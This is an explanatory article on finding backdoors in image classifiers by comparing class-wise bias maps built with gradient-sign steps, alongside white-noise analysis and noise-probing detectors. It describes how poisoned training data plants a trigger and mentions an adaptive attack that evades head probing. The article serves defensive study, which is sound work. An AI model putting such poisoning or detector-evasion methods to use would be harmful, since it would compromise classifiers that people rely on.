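# Detecting Backdoors in Image Classifiers by Comparing Class-Wise Bias Maps

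## What is a backdoored image classifier, and what can an inspector do with its gradients?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers (the weights) are set by training on labelled examples. A backdoor is a hidden rule in such a network that makes it return a label an attacker chose in advance when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. The classifier behaves normally on ordinary images. Backdoors are also called trojans, as in the title of the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

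The threat exists because training is expensive, so many users outsource it to a cloud service or download a finished network and adapt it. In *BadNets*, which became the standard first example in this field, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed what a dishonest supplier could do. One of their networks recognised US traffic signs about as well as an honestly trained one (89.3% average accuracy against 90.0%), but it labelled stop signs as speed-limit signs about 90% of the time when they had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on them. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

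Borji (2020), in *Adversarial examples are useful too!*, proposed a fairly simple way to look for a backdoor in a suspect network without knowing the trigger. The inspector uses the network's own gradients to push images toward each class, averages the results into one "bias map" per class, and compares the maps with those of a clean network.

### How altered training data plants the rule

Borji used MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. He left CIFAR-10, a harder set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, for later work. He first trained a small network on the unaltered digits. He then took 2,000 randomly chosen eights, added a small C-shaped patch near the top right corner of each, and changed their labels from 8 to 9. The remaining eights kept their correct label. Finally, he fine-tuned the network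 on the altered data, continuing from the weights it already had. The source class is 8, whose images received the trigger patch and the false label, and the target class is 9, which the model predicts when the trigger is present.

It helps to see why ordinary training produces the backdoor with no further effort from the attacker. Training searches for the weights θ that make the total error on the training set as small as possible. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the objective for an altered training set as a sum of two parts:

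$$\theta_\alpha = \arg\min_\theta \left( \sum_{\text{benign}} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i), \tilde{y}_i) \right)$$

Here L measures the error on one image, f is the network, x is an unaltered example with label y, and the tilde marks an example that the attacker altered. Both sums use the same error measure and training algorithm. In Borji's case, the first sum contains eights without the patch, labelled 8, and the second contains eights with the patch, labelled 9. Since he picked the 2,000 at random, the patch is the only systematic difference between the two groups of images. A network can therefore fit both groups only by using the patch to choose the label, unless it memorises individual images.

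Gu and colleagues had run the same kind of attack on MNIST, using either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. They checked that this corner is always dark in the original images, so that no clean image would accidentally trigger the backdoor. With the single pixel, they tried all 90 ordered pairs of different digits. In the least successful of these attacks, 0.09% of the triggered images did not receive the attacker's chosen label.

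Attackers can also edit the weights of a finished model directly instead of altering the training data. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe this method in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, though they still treat BadNets-style data poisoning as the canonical case.

### Why ordinary testing misses it

Measuring the accuracy of a model from an untrusted source on images the source never saw will not reveal a backdoor, because those images do not contain the trigger. In the 90 single-pixel attacks, the error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of the honest baseline, and in some cases 0.05 points below it, so a minimum accuracy requirement would not screen these models out.

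Wang, Yao and colleagues report similar results in *Neural Cleanse*. They planted a backdoor in an MNIST classifier, using a white 4 × 4 square in the corner of the image as the trigger. The backdoored model's accuracy on clean images was 98.54%, against 98.88% for a clean model. Its attack success rate, the share of triggered images that it assigns to the target class, was 99.90%.

Borji compared true and predicted labels for each class in a confusion matrix, which could have revealed unusual confusion between eights and nines that an overall average would hide. On the clean test set, the backdoored model's matrix resembled the clean model's. When he added the patch to every eight in the test set, the backdoored model classified almost all of them as nines, but only someone who already has the trigger can run this second test.

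Gu and colleagues found that a larger share of altered images in the training set lowers the error on triggered images but raises it on clean ones. An attacker can easily avoid this added error on clean images, since the researchers' attack already succeeded when altered images made up 10% of the training data.

### One source class or all of them

Backdoors differ in which images they affect. A source-agnostic backdoor sends any image with the trigger to the target class. A source-specific backdoor works only when the trigger appears on an image from a class the attacker selected. For example, the classifier might label an 8 with the trigger as a 9 but still label a 3 with the trigger as a 3. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, calls the two types "class-agnostic" and "class-specific", while Wang and colleagues call them "complete" and "partial". Gu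 and colleagues also built an "all-to-all" backdoor, in which the trigger turns each digit into the next one up, so every class is both a source and a target. It mislabelled more than 99% of triggered digits.

The distinction matters to an inspector because most defences are designed for source-agnostic backdoors. A defence that searches for one small pattern that sends every image to the same class may find nothing if the pattern only works on images of eights. According to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), most countermeasures are ineffective against source-specific attacks.

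Borji's attack has a single source class, but the resulting backdoor may not be strictly source-specific. His altered data contained patched eights but no patched threes, so the training objective did not constrain how the network classified a patched three. It might well classify it as a 9. An attacker who wanted to confine the backdoor to eights would have to add patched images of the other digits with their correct labels. Borji tested the patch only on source images, so his results don't show whether it also works on other digits.

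### What the inspector has to work with

In Borji's setting, the inspector has the suspect model, including its weights, and can compute anything that follows from them. Guo and colleagues call this a white-box defence, as opposed to a black-box one, where the defender sees only inputs and outputs. The inspector may also have a reference model that they trust to be clean. They don't know the trigger, the altered images or the target class, or even whether the suspect model has a backdoor.

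These assumptions are less demanding in one respect than those of Wang and colleagues, who assume that the defender has a set of correctly labelled images. Borji's procedure can start from a blank image, white noise, or unlabelled images. The assumption that the inspector has a reference model is more delicate. In Borji's experiments, the reference is the network that the attacker started fine-tuning from, so the two models differ only in what the fine-tuning changed. This is about as favourable as the comparison could be. An inspector with an independently trained reference would see other differences too.

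An inspector cannot realistically find the trigger by guessing. A patch of 4 × 4 pixels, each with one of 256 grey levels, can take 256¹⁶ forms, or roughly 3 × 10³⁸, not counting its possible positions in the image. The problem is approachable because a neural network is differentiable, so the inspector can calculate how the network's output would change if any pixel became slightly brighter.

### From pixels to a loss, and back again

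The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Suppose a network with only three classes gives an image the logits 4 for "8", 2 for "9" and 0 for "3". The probabilities are then about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The cross-entropy loss for a class y is the negative logarithm of that class's probability, J(x, y) = −log p(y|x). For this image, the loss is 0.14 if the label is 8, 2.14 if the label is 9, and 4.14 if the label is 3. The loss grows as the label's probability falls.

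Training uses the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights. The images and labels stay fixed, and each step moves the weights a little in a direction that lowers the loss. An inspector can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels. For an MNIST image, this gradient is a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel brightens. Backpropagation computes both gradients. With the pixel gradient, the inspector can change an image little by little until it fits a chosen class of the trained network. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes this procedure, starting from an image of zeros, as a way to draw a picture of what a network has learnt about a class.

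One detail affects what such pictures mean. Differentiating the loss for a chosen class t with respect to a pixel xᵢ gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i}$$

A change to a pixel can therefore lower the loss for "9" either by raising the logit of 9 or by lowering the logits of other classes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* reports optimising the logit itself to keep the optimisation focused on the class in question. Borji's method uses the loss, so an image that he has pushed toward 9 may contain evidence against 8 or 4 as well as evidence for 9.

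### The fast gradient sign method

The particular update that Borji borrowed comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that make a classifier err. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. In its original, untargeted form it raises the loss on the true class y:

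$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient (+1, −1, or 0 if the gradient is zero). The step size ε then sets how far each pixel moves. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, a pixel at 0.4 moves to 0.5 or 0.3, whether the loss depends on it strongly or hardly at all.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such a crude step is so effective. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixels and the weights have average magnitude m, then moving every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the score raises it by εmn. With 784 pixels, an average magnitude of 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the score rises by 3.9, although no pixel moves by more than a tenth of its range. In the three-class example above, that would raise the logit of 9 from 2 to 5.9, past its rival's 4. Random changes of the same size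 would mostly cancel out.

The targeted form flips the sign and replaces the true class with a class t of one's choice, so that the step lowers the loss on t:

$$x' = x - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t))$$

This form suits an inspector because a blank image or a patch of noise has no true class to move away from, and because the inspector wants to go through every class in turn.

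A single step relies on the gradient at the starting point, which soon becomes inaccurate as the image changes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient before each one. After every step they clipped the pixels to the valid range and to within ε of the original image, resetting any value outside these limits to the nearest permitted one. They set the ε limit because they wanted changes that a person would barely notice.

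An inspector has no need to be discreet. Borji's update keeps only the general clip:

$$x \leftarrow \text{clip}(x - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t)))$$

Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so ten steps of 0.1 can turn a black pixel white and move the image far from its starting point.

FGSM works on clean networks as well as backdoored ones. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise the error rate of a simple clean classifier to 99.9%. An inspector who can turn a blank image into a "9" therefore doesn't yet know whether the model has a backdoor. Any evidence has to come from which pixels changed and whether the same pixels change in a clean model.

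## How did averaging random noise come to reveal what a classifier looks for?

The idea of averaging the images that a classifier puts in the same class comes from experiments on people. To find out which parts of a sound or image a person relies on to make a decision, psychologists added random noise to it and recorded how the noise affected the answers. According to *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues*, Ahumada and Lovell devised the method for a question about hearing, but vision researchers have used it most. They call the resulting picture a classification image.

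### Sorting noise by the answer

In a typical experiment, the observer sees one of two faint signals, say a 1 or a 7, under a fresh sample of white noise (every pixel is random and independent of the others) and answers which signal it was. The experimenter sorts the noise samples by signal and answer, averages each group, and subtracts:

$$c = (\bar{n}^{12} + \bar{n}^{22}) - (\bar{n}^{11} + \bar{n}^{21})$$

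The first superscript is the signal and the second is the answer, so n̄¹² is the average noise over trials in which the observer saw signal 1 but answered 2. The formula can be rearranged to subtract the average noise for one answer from that for the other, separately for each signal, as Ahumada (2001) recommends in *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*. A pixel with a high value in c tended to be bright when the observer answered 2, while a value near zero means the pixel had little influence on the answer.

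To see why this recovers something about the observer, suppose that the observer multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and answers 2 if the total is above zero. The list of weights, w, is the observer's template. Any noise image n splits into a part that lies along w and a remainder at right angles to it. The remainder adds nothing to the total, so it has no effect on the answer and averages out over many trials. The part along w decides the answer, so it is positive in the trials answered 2 and negative in those answered 1. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and no signal at all, the difference between the two averages is

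$$E[n \mid 2] - E[n \mid 1] = 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\sigma\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert} \approx 1.6\,\sigma\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

which is the template itself, up to scale.

This argument assumes a linear observer. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* calls linearity a strong assumption and warns that the classification image may be distorted without it. Victor (2005), in *Analyzing Receptive Fields, Classification Images and Functional Images*, cautions that averaging and subtracting is intuitive but may be inaccurate. A neural network is not linear, so the mathematics doesn't guarantee what its averages will look like.

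The derivation also suggests the experimenter can leave the signal out. In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, Gosselin and Schyns showed people only white noise. The observers firmly believed they saw a letter S in one experiment and a smile on a face in the other, and the researchers used these answers to reconstruct pictures of what the observers had been looking for. Such experiments are slow because they typically require thousands of trials per participant, according to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*.

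### A million noise images through a digit classifier

Researchers can run far more trials on a neural network than on a person. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, first tried the method on a network that distinguishes between two digits, using about 10 million mixtures of digit and noise. The template faded as they increased the proportion of noise, but it was still recognisable when the images contained no digit.

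Borji and Lin then generated 1 million white-noise images of 28 × 28 pixels and passed them through a ten-class MNIST network with 99.2% test accuracy. Each digit's bias map is simply the average of the noise images that the network assigned to it. Psychologists had already extended classification images to tasks with more than two possible answers, as Murray (2011) describes in *Classification images*.

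The maps for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise as digits. When the researchers fed the ten maps back into the network, it classified all of them correctly except the map for 8, which it labelled a 2. It had also put most of the noise images in class 8. Borji and Lin suggest that this may be because an 8 shares much of its structure with other digits.

The researchers measured how much information the maps contain by using them as a crude classifier. They multiplied each test digit by each map, pixel by pixel, summed the products, and chose the class whose map gave the highest total. This template matching classified 25.8% of the MNIST test digits correctly, compared with 10% by chance. Using the average training image of each digit instead of the maps gave 63.1%, but computing those averages requires labelled data.

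A map can be informative without looking like a digit. Borji and Lin repeated the procedure with logistic regression, a linear classifier, and got maps that did not resemble digits but classified 47.6% of the test set correctly, almost twice the figure for the recognisable maps. This is less surprising given the linear argument above, which implies that the maps show the classifier's weights, and these need not look like digits.

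The CIFAR-10 maps, averaged from 1 million colour noise images, did not resemble their classes either. Borji and Lin suspect that the photographs are too poorly aligned for an average to have a clear shape. Template matching with these maps had an accuracy of 23.71%. Using the mean training images instead gave 28.69%, so even averages of real photographs make poor templates on this dataset.

The method had a more basic problem on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many classes received no noise images, so they had no map to inspect. Borji and Lin used 1 million noise images with some structure borrowed from CIFAR-10 photographs. ResNet152, a standard network, assigned none of them to 564 of the classes, and another, GoogLeNet, put them all in one class, leaving the other 999 empty. This may be partly because the networks had learnt from 224 × 224 images and the noise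 images were only 32 × 32.

### Three hidden patches

Borji and Lin also tested whether the maps could expose altered training data. They called this an "adversarial patch attack", but in the terms used here it is a backdoor, planted in the same way as in BadNets. They made three altered training sets:

- On MNIST, they put a 3 × 3 x-shape in the top left corner of half the 0s and relabelled those images as 1.
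- In a separate copy of MNIST, they put a c-shape in the top right corner of half the 8s and relabelled them as 9. Borji used this pairing again in 2020.
- On CIFAR-10, they put an H-shape in the top right of half the birds and relabelled them as cats.

Both MNIST networks were almost perfect on clean test images. When the researchers added the patch to every 0, or to every 8, in the test set, the networks misclassified all of those digits. The CIFAR-10 network also behaved normally on clean data.

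In both MNIST cases, the bias maps resembled those of the clean network, except for a strong new response in the corner where the patch was. Borji and Lin report that the CIFAR-10 maps also revealed the tampering, even though the maps on that dataset don't look like birds or cats. These results were promising, but they come from one network per patch, and the researchers judged the maps by eye after placing the patches themselves.

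As a check, they used a more direct calculation, averaging the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels over the MNIST training images of each digit. In the network with the 8-to-9 backdoor, the average for 8 had a small region at the top right where brighter pixels raised the loss, making the network less likely to classify the image as 8. When they added the patch to all the 8s and relabelled them as 9, the average for 9 had a region in the same place where brighter pixels lowered the loss.

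Both signs are as expected from the backdoor, but the response was slight and weaker than in the bias maps. One likely reason is that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero as the probability of the label approaches one, and a well-trained network is confident about most of its training images. Computing the average gradient also requires real images, and the map for 9 required images that already had the trigger, which an inspector doesn't have.

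Gradients can give a clearer signal when they are computed on noisy images. In *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*, Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020) added noise to the input, computed the gradient of every logit, and kept the largest value at each pixel. In a CIFAR-10 network with a 3 × 3 trigger in the lower right corner, the trigger pixels had large values.

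### Counting the noise instead of averaging it

The number of noise images assigned to each class may also reveal a backdoor. Erichson and colleagues found that as they added stronger noise to images, a backdoored network assigned more of them to the target class, with high confidence. They therefore measured the share of noisy images for which the network gives some class a probability above a limit such as 0.95. On MNIST, this share was 11% for a clean network and between 66% and 97% for networks with a patch backdoor. Pure white noise worked about as well as noisy photographs or digits, so the test needs no data. But the researchers chose the noise strength by finding where clean and backdoored networks differed most, which an inspector with only one suspect model can't do.

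Ren and Li (2024), in *ProP*, made the class shares themselves the signal. They add very strong random noise to the output of every layer as well as feeding in random inputs, run the network T times, and record the winning class k* each time:

$$P(k) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{I}(k_t^* = k)$$

The indicator 𝕀 is 1 when class k wins and 0 otherwise. Ren and Li found that clean models spread the wins over several classes, while backdoored models gave nearly all of them to the target class. They summarise the distribution in a "benign score":

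$$\beta_s = (1 - p_{\max}) \times \frac{s_{\text{rest}}}{s_{\text{all}}}$$

Here p_max is the largest share, s_all is the standard deviation of all the shares, and s_rest is the standard deviation without the largest. On CIFAR-10, clean models averaged 0.576 and backdoored ones at most 0.005. Ren and Li set a threshold empirically and report that it detected every backdoored model across three datasets and five attacks.

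One reason to be careful with this result is that the score can be zero even when the distribution is fairly balanced. If one class has a share of 19% and nine others have 9% each, s_rest is zero and so is the score. The signal also depends on the size of the network. On a dataset of German traffic signs, the smallest backdoored network in a series scored 0.253, and the score fell to 0.003 only after Ren and Li added three more convolutional layers.

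Noise can also concentrate in one class when no backdoor has been planted. In Borji and Lin's counts, a clean MNIST network classified most of the noise as 8, and GoogLeNet put all of it in one class. Ren and Li inject noise at every layer rather than only at the input, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, an inspector who sees one class attract most of the noise should first check how clean models of the same kind behave.

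Yu, Yin and colleagues later tested the idea at a much larger scale in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026). They skipped most of the network and fed random numbers directly into its last part, the "head", which turns internal features into class scores. They flagged a model if one class received an unusually high average probability. This method caught 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. When they used only the share of random inputs on which each class scored highest, they caught 96.49% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 4.9% of clean ones.

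These figures depend on thresholds that Yu and colleagues tuned on 85 clean and 485 backdoored models. An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it by freezing a clean model's head while planting the backdoor. This attack cut detection to 10.7% on CIFAR-10, though probing one block earlier in the network restored it to 92.1%.

Researchers have extended the class-share signal to object detectors, which find and label several objects in one image. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a small set of clean samples instead of noise and compares the distribution of predicted classes with one derived from training data statistics.

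Counting can identify a likely target class, but the inspector still needs a map to see what the trigger looks like and where it is.

### The cost in samples, and the case for gradients

Borji and Lin computed maps from 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million noise images, and digit shapes began to appear at about 10,000. The linear observer roughly explains why so many are needed. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image matter equally, each pixel shifts by about 0.8σ/28, or 0.03σ, in the average of the images given one answer. The random error in an average of N images is σ/√N. With 1,000 images given that answer, the error is about as large as the shift, and with 10,000 it is about a third as large.

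Computing time is a minor issue. Borji and Lin passed 1 million small images through ResNet152 in about two minutes on one GPU. A harder problem is that the classifier assigns noise images to classes very unevenly. In one run on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, it put 484,047 of the million noise images in one class and 3 in another, too few for their average to look like anything but noise. An inspector who doesn't know the target class needs a usable map for every class, and generating more noise is a very inefficient way to get enough images for the rare ones.

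One remedy is to make the noise less random. Borji and Lin described the MNIST training digits as sums of small striped patterns, extracted the 250 main ways these sums vary, and generated noise by choosing random values for them. This raised template-matching accuracy on MNIST from 25.8% to 35.5% but lowered it slightly on CIFAR-10, to 21.67%. They also trained image generators only until faint digit-like shapes appeared, and about 100 of the resulting images were enough.

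This shortcut needs unlabelled data, and it can make a backdoor harder to find. Noise modelled on clean digits will rarely brighten a corner that is always dark in those digits, such as the one where Gu and colleagues put their trigger.

Classifying a noise image gives only one label out of ten, whereas a single gradient calculation on the same image indicates how to change every pixel to favour a chosen class. Gradients therefore remove the need to wait for noise images that happen to receive that label, and even a class that random noise never reaches can have a map. However, calculating them requires access to the network's weights, while white-noise analysis needs only its predicted labels.

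## How is a bias map computed with gradient-sign steps, and how does it show the target class?

In Borji's method, the inspector pushes images toward a class with gradient-sign steps, then sorts them by the label they receive and averages each group. The sorting and averaging are also the last stage of white-noise analysis, which uses random images instead. DeepDream, a Google program that exaggerates the patterns a network detects in a picture, had already popularized changing images with pixel gradients.

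### The procedure, line by line

The procedure, which Borji calls Algorithm I, is a loop over classes with a loop over starting inputs inside it. For the suspect model, the inspector does the following:

1. Choose a class t, for example the digit 9.
2. Take a starting input x, which can be a blank image, white noise or an unlabelled digit.
3. Apply the targeted update several times, recomputing the gradient before each step:

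$$x \leftarrow \text{clip}(x - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t)))$$

4. Run the finished image through the model and note the predicted class.
5. File the image under the predicted class, whether or not that class is t.
6. After going through all the starting inputs for all the classes, average each file pixel by pixel.

If S_k is the set of finished images that the model labels k, the bias map of class k is

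$$M_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|} \sum_{x \in S_k} x$$

The inspector then repeats the procedure on the reference model and compares the two maps for each class. It makes sense to use the same starting inputs and settings for both models, so that any difference between the maps comes from the models.

Images are grouped by the class the model predicts, so a class's map can include images that were pushed toward another class. Suppose the inspector pushes 1,000 noise images toward 4, and the model labels 950 of them as 4 and 50 as 9. Those 50 are grouped with the images pushed toward 9 that the model also labels as 9. A class can therefore end up with more than 1,000 images, or with none if the model never predicts it. If every push succeeds, grouping by predicted class gives the same maps as grouping by intended class.

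One reason to group by predicted class is that it preserves the meaning of a bias map from Borji and Lin's earlier work. It also works with untargeted steps, which Borji allows as an alternative. These steps aim at no particular class, so the prediction is the only label available.

The comparison also requires a reference model with the same list of classes. Borji suggests that the reference could be a "backbone", a general-purpose network that others fine-tune for their own tasks. This is realistic because a supplier often starts from a public network that the inspector can also download. But if a backbone trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object has no "speed-limit sign" class, it has no map to compare with the suspect model's map for that class. Borji's experiments avoid this problem because both networks classify the same ten digits.

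### What ten steps do to a pixel

With ε = 0.1, ten upward steps take a pixel from 0 (black) to 1.0 (white), while ten downward steps leave it at 0 because clipping resets negative values to 0.

A map made from a black image shows only where more brightness helps the class, either by raising its logit or by lowering other classes' logits. It can't show where darkness helps, because a pixel that the gradient keeps pushing down stays black, just like one that has never moved. Goodfellow and colleagues note that MNIST pixels are close to binary, each roughly encoding "ink" or "no ink", so a white pixel in the map can be read as a place where ink favours the class.

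Most pixels don't get ten pushes in the same direction, because the gradient changes as the image changes. What happens to them depends on the order of the pushes and on the step size. The values below follow from the update rule for a pixel that starts at black:

| Direction of the ten steps | Final value, ε = 0.1 | Final value, ε = 0.5 | Final value, ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up every time | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
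| Down every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seven up, then three down | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Three down, then seven up | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alternately down and up | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

With ε = 0.9, the last step almost completely determines the result, because an upward step leaves any pixel at 0.9 or above and a downward step leaves it at 0.1 or below. That is why the pixel in the bottom row ends up nearly white although the gradient pointed towards brightening it only half the time. With ε = 0.5, two successive steps in the same direction are enough to turn any pixel black or white. With ε = 0.1 this can take ten steps, so the final value depends on more of the earlier gradients.

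Large steps are also less reliable because a gradient only describes the effect of small changes. A step of 0.9 turns black pixels across the image almost white, and the gradient at the old image may not accurately predict how the network responds to the new one. Kurakin and colleagues saw a related effect on ImageNet photographs, where a single large step destroyed the content of the image, while many small steps made much finer changes and misled the classifier more often.

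Kurakin and colleagues used far smaller steps than Borji. They changed each pixel by one grey level out of 256 per step and, in most of their experiments, limited the total change to 16 levels, which they reached in about 20 steps. Borji's smallest step was about 25 levels, with no limit on the total change. Borji uses ε for the step size, while Kurakin and colleagues use α for the step size and ε for the limit on the total change.

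A pixel reaches full white because its gradient keeps the same sign from step to step. The update ignores the size of the gradient, so a pixel's brightness doesn't measure how much it matters.

In a linear classifier with two classes, each pixel's gradient has the same sign for every image, so ten steps of 0.1 from a black image turn pixels white where the weights favour the chosen class and leave the rest black. Goodfellow and colleagues drew the signs of the weights for a logistic regression that separates 3s from 7s, and found that a person could not readily tell that the pattern was related to those digits. The procedure therefore doesn't guarantee maps that look like digits. When a convolutional network does produce such maps, it is presumably because its gradients respond to strokes that have already begun to form.

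The steps also stay the same size when the loss is nearly zero, unlike those of ordinary gradient descent, so the image keeps changing even after the model gives class t a probability of 0.999. An attacker could stop as soon as the label changed, which might take only a step or two, judging by the earlier estimate for a linear model. An inspector continues past that point to get a legible picture of what the model associates with the class.

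### Blank images, noise and real digits

Borji's paper doesn't define "blank", but it most naturally means an image of zeros, since MNIST digits are light strokes on a black background. The arithmetic above starts from zero for this reason. If the blank image were mid-grey instead, five steps of 0.1 could take a pixel to either end of the range, and the map would show evidence against the class as well as for it.

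Starting from a blank image requires no data and involves no randomness, so one image per class is enough. But the whole map then depends on a single sequence of steps, and the first step uses limited information. Borji's network begins by sliding 20 small filters across the image. On a blank image, each filter gives the same value at every position. If that value is negative, the network sets it to zero everywhere, and no gradient passes back through that filter. The first step therefore depends only on the filters that give a positive value.

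Each white-noise image activates different filters in different places and leads to a different sequence of steps. The inspector therefore needs many noise images, and averaging the results shows what the sequences have in common. If the noise is uniform between 0 and 1, each pixel averages about 0.5 before the optimisation starts. Ten steps of 0.1 in one direction take a pixel to the end of the range, whatever its starting value.

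If a pixel ends up white in 800 of the 1,000 images grouped under 9 and black in the other 200, its value in the map is 0.8. This value shows how consistently the model favours white at that pixel across many starting points. Values near 0.5 indicate no consistent preference, and lower values, which appear darker, indicate that white there counts against the class. A map made from noise is therefore more informative than one made from a black image, which cannot show evidence against the class.

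Unlabelled digits are useful starting images because they resemble the model's training data, so the gradients are computed where training has shaped the model's behaviour. Most of their pixels are black and behave as they do in a blank image, but the steps can also erase strokes. Traces of the starting digits may remain in the maps. If the inspector uses the same mixture of digits for every class and for both models, these traces should be broadly similar across the maps and are unlikely to be mistaken for a trigger.

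Gradient steps can start from real digits and still find a patch in a corner where those digits are always dark, because the steps can brighten a pixel that is black in every starting image. Noise modelled on clean digits is weaker here because it rarely brightens such a corner by chance.

Borji used no regularisation, meaning extra terms or smoothing that steer the optimisation toward natural-looking images, although he notes that work such as DeepDream usually uses it. When the starting images are noise or data, averaging has some of the same effect because it suppresses pixels that brighten in only a few of the images. A map from a single blank image involves no averaging, so it lacks this effect.

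### Four planted backdoors

Borji tested the procedure on four source–target pairs: 8→9, 0→3, 4→7 and 2→5. For each pair, he planted a backdoor by adding a patch at a fixed position to 2,000 images of the source digit, about a third of its roughly 6,000 training images in MNIST.

All four backdoors worked as the first had. The networks were still over 95% accurate on clean test images and assigned almost all patched source images to the target class.

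For the 8→9 backdoor, he first made maps from a single blank image, with ε = 0.1 and 10, 30 or 100 iterations. With more iterations, later gradient steps can correct pixels that moved in the wrong direction early on.

The maps resembled digits. In the backdoored network's map of 9, the top right was bright, where the C-shaped patch had been in the training images. The same area was dark in the clean network's map of 9. The maps of the other digits looked similar in the two networks.

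If one class has a bright region in the suspect model's map that is missing from the reference model's map, that class is the likely target. The region also gives a first idea of where the trigger is and what it looks like. The source class doesn't stand out this way, and Borji acknowledges that Algorithm I reveals only the target.

Comparing the suspect model's maps with reference maps is more reliable than examining them alone, because the reference maps show which bright areas belong to the digit. A bright area at the top right of a map of 9 is suspicious if detached from the digit, but a map of 5 or 7 may have a legitimate stroke near there.

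Borji then made maps from 1,000 samples of noise or data, with ten iterations and an ε of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. He found these maps more appealing than the ones from a blank image, especially those made from data with ε = 0.1. The results for the other three backdoors were similar. He also wrote, without giving figures, that moderate values of ε worked better. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, since the map mostly records the last gradient when ε is 0.9.

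These results are encouraging because the same kind of difference appeared for four pairs of digits and with different starting inputs, but they come from an easy case. Each trigger was a visible patch that always occupied the same pixels, so averaging reinforced it, and Borji knew where to look. The unaffected maps were similar partly because Borji fine-tuned each backdoored network from its own reference. Borji reports that the clean models' maps changed little between experiments, but this doesn't show how much they would vary between networks with different architectures or training data.

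### Should more blank images change the map?

Besides the maps from one blank image, Borji made a set from 100 blank samples with ten iterations each. Borji writes in the caption that increasing the number of samples "does change the outcome", which is puzzling.

If the 100 images are identical, this shouldn't happen. A deterministic network always gives the same gradient for the same input, so all the copies pushed toward a given class go through the same ten steps and end up identical. Their average is therefore the same as the map from one image. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, can make a network behave randomly if it is left on by mistake during testing. But the network definition that Borji printed contains only convolutional, pooling and fully connected layers, all of which are deterministic.

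The simplest explanation is that the caption is missing the word "not". Another is that the "blank" samples contained small random differences. Rounding errors on a graphics processor could also matter in principle, because they may flip the sign of a gradient very close to zero, and the update then moves the pixel by a full ε in the other direction.

The puzzle doesn't affect the main result, which appears in the maps from a single blank image as well as in those from noise and data. Anyone who repeats the experiment and gets different maps from identical starting images should first check that dropout is off, since otherwise some of the differences between the suspect and the reference may also be random.

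### What the maps cost

Borji presents needing fewer samples as the main advantage over white-noise analysis. With ten classes and 1,000 starting inputs per class, the inspector needs 10,000 optimised images per model, whereas he and Lin had used on the order of millions of noise images.

Producing and sorting 10,000 optimised images takes about a fifth to a third of the computation needed to classify a million noise images, a much smaller saving than the hundredfold difference in image count. Each optimised image takes ten gradient calculations, which makes 100,000 in total, plus 10,000 predictions to sort the results. A gradient calculation takes roughly two or three times as much computation as a prediction, because it runs through the network forwards and then backwards. The total is therefore equivalent to about 210,000 to 310,000 predictions. Borji and Lin also saw digit shapes begin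 to appear with only 10,000 noise images, though those maps were much rougher.

The number of gradient calculations grows in proportion to the number of classes, so a classifier with 1,000 classes would require 10 million at the same settings. Each calculation also takes more compute if the network is larger. White noise doesn't require a fixed number of calculations per class, but it left hundreds of ImageNet classes without any images.

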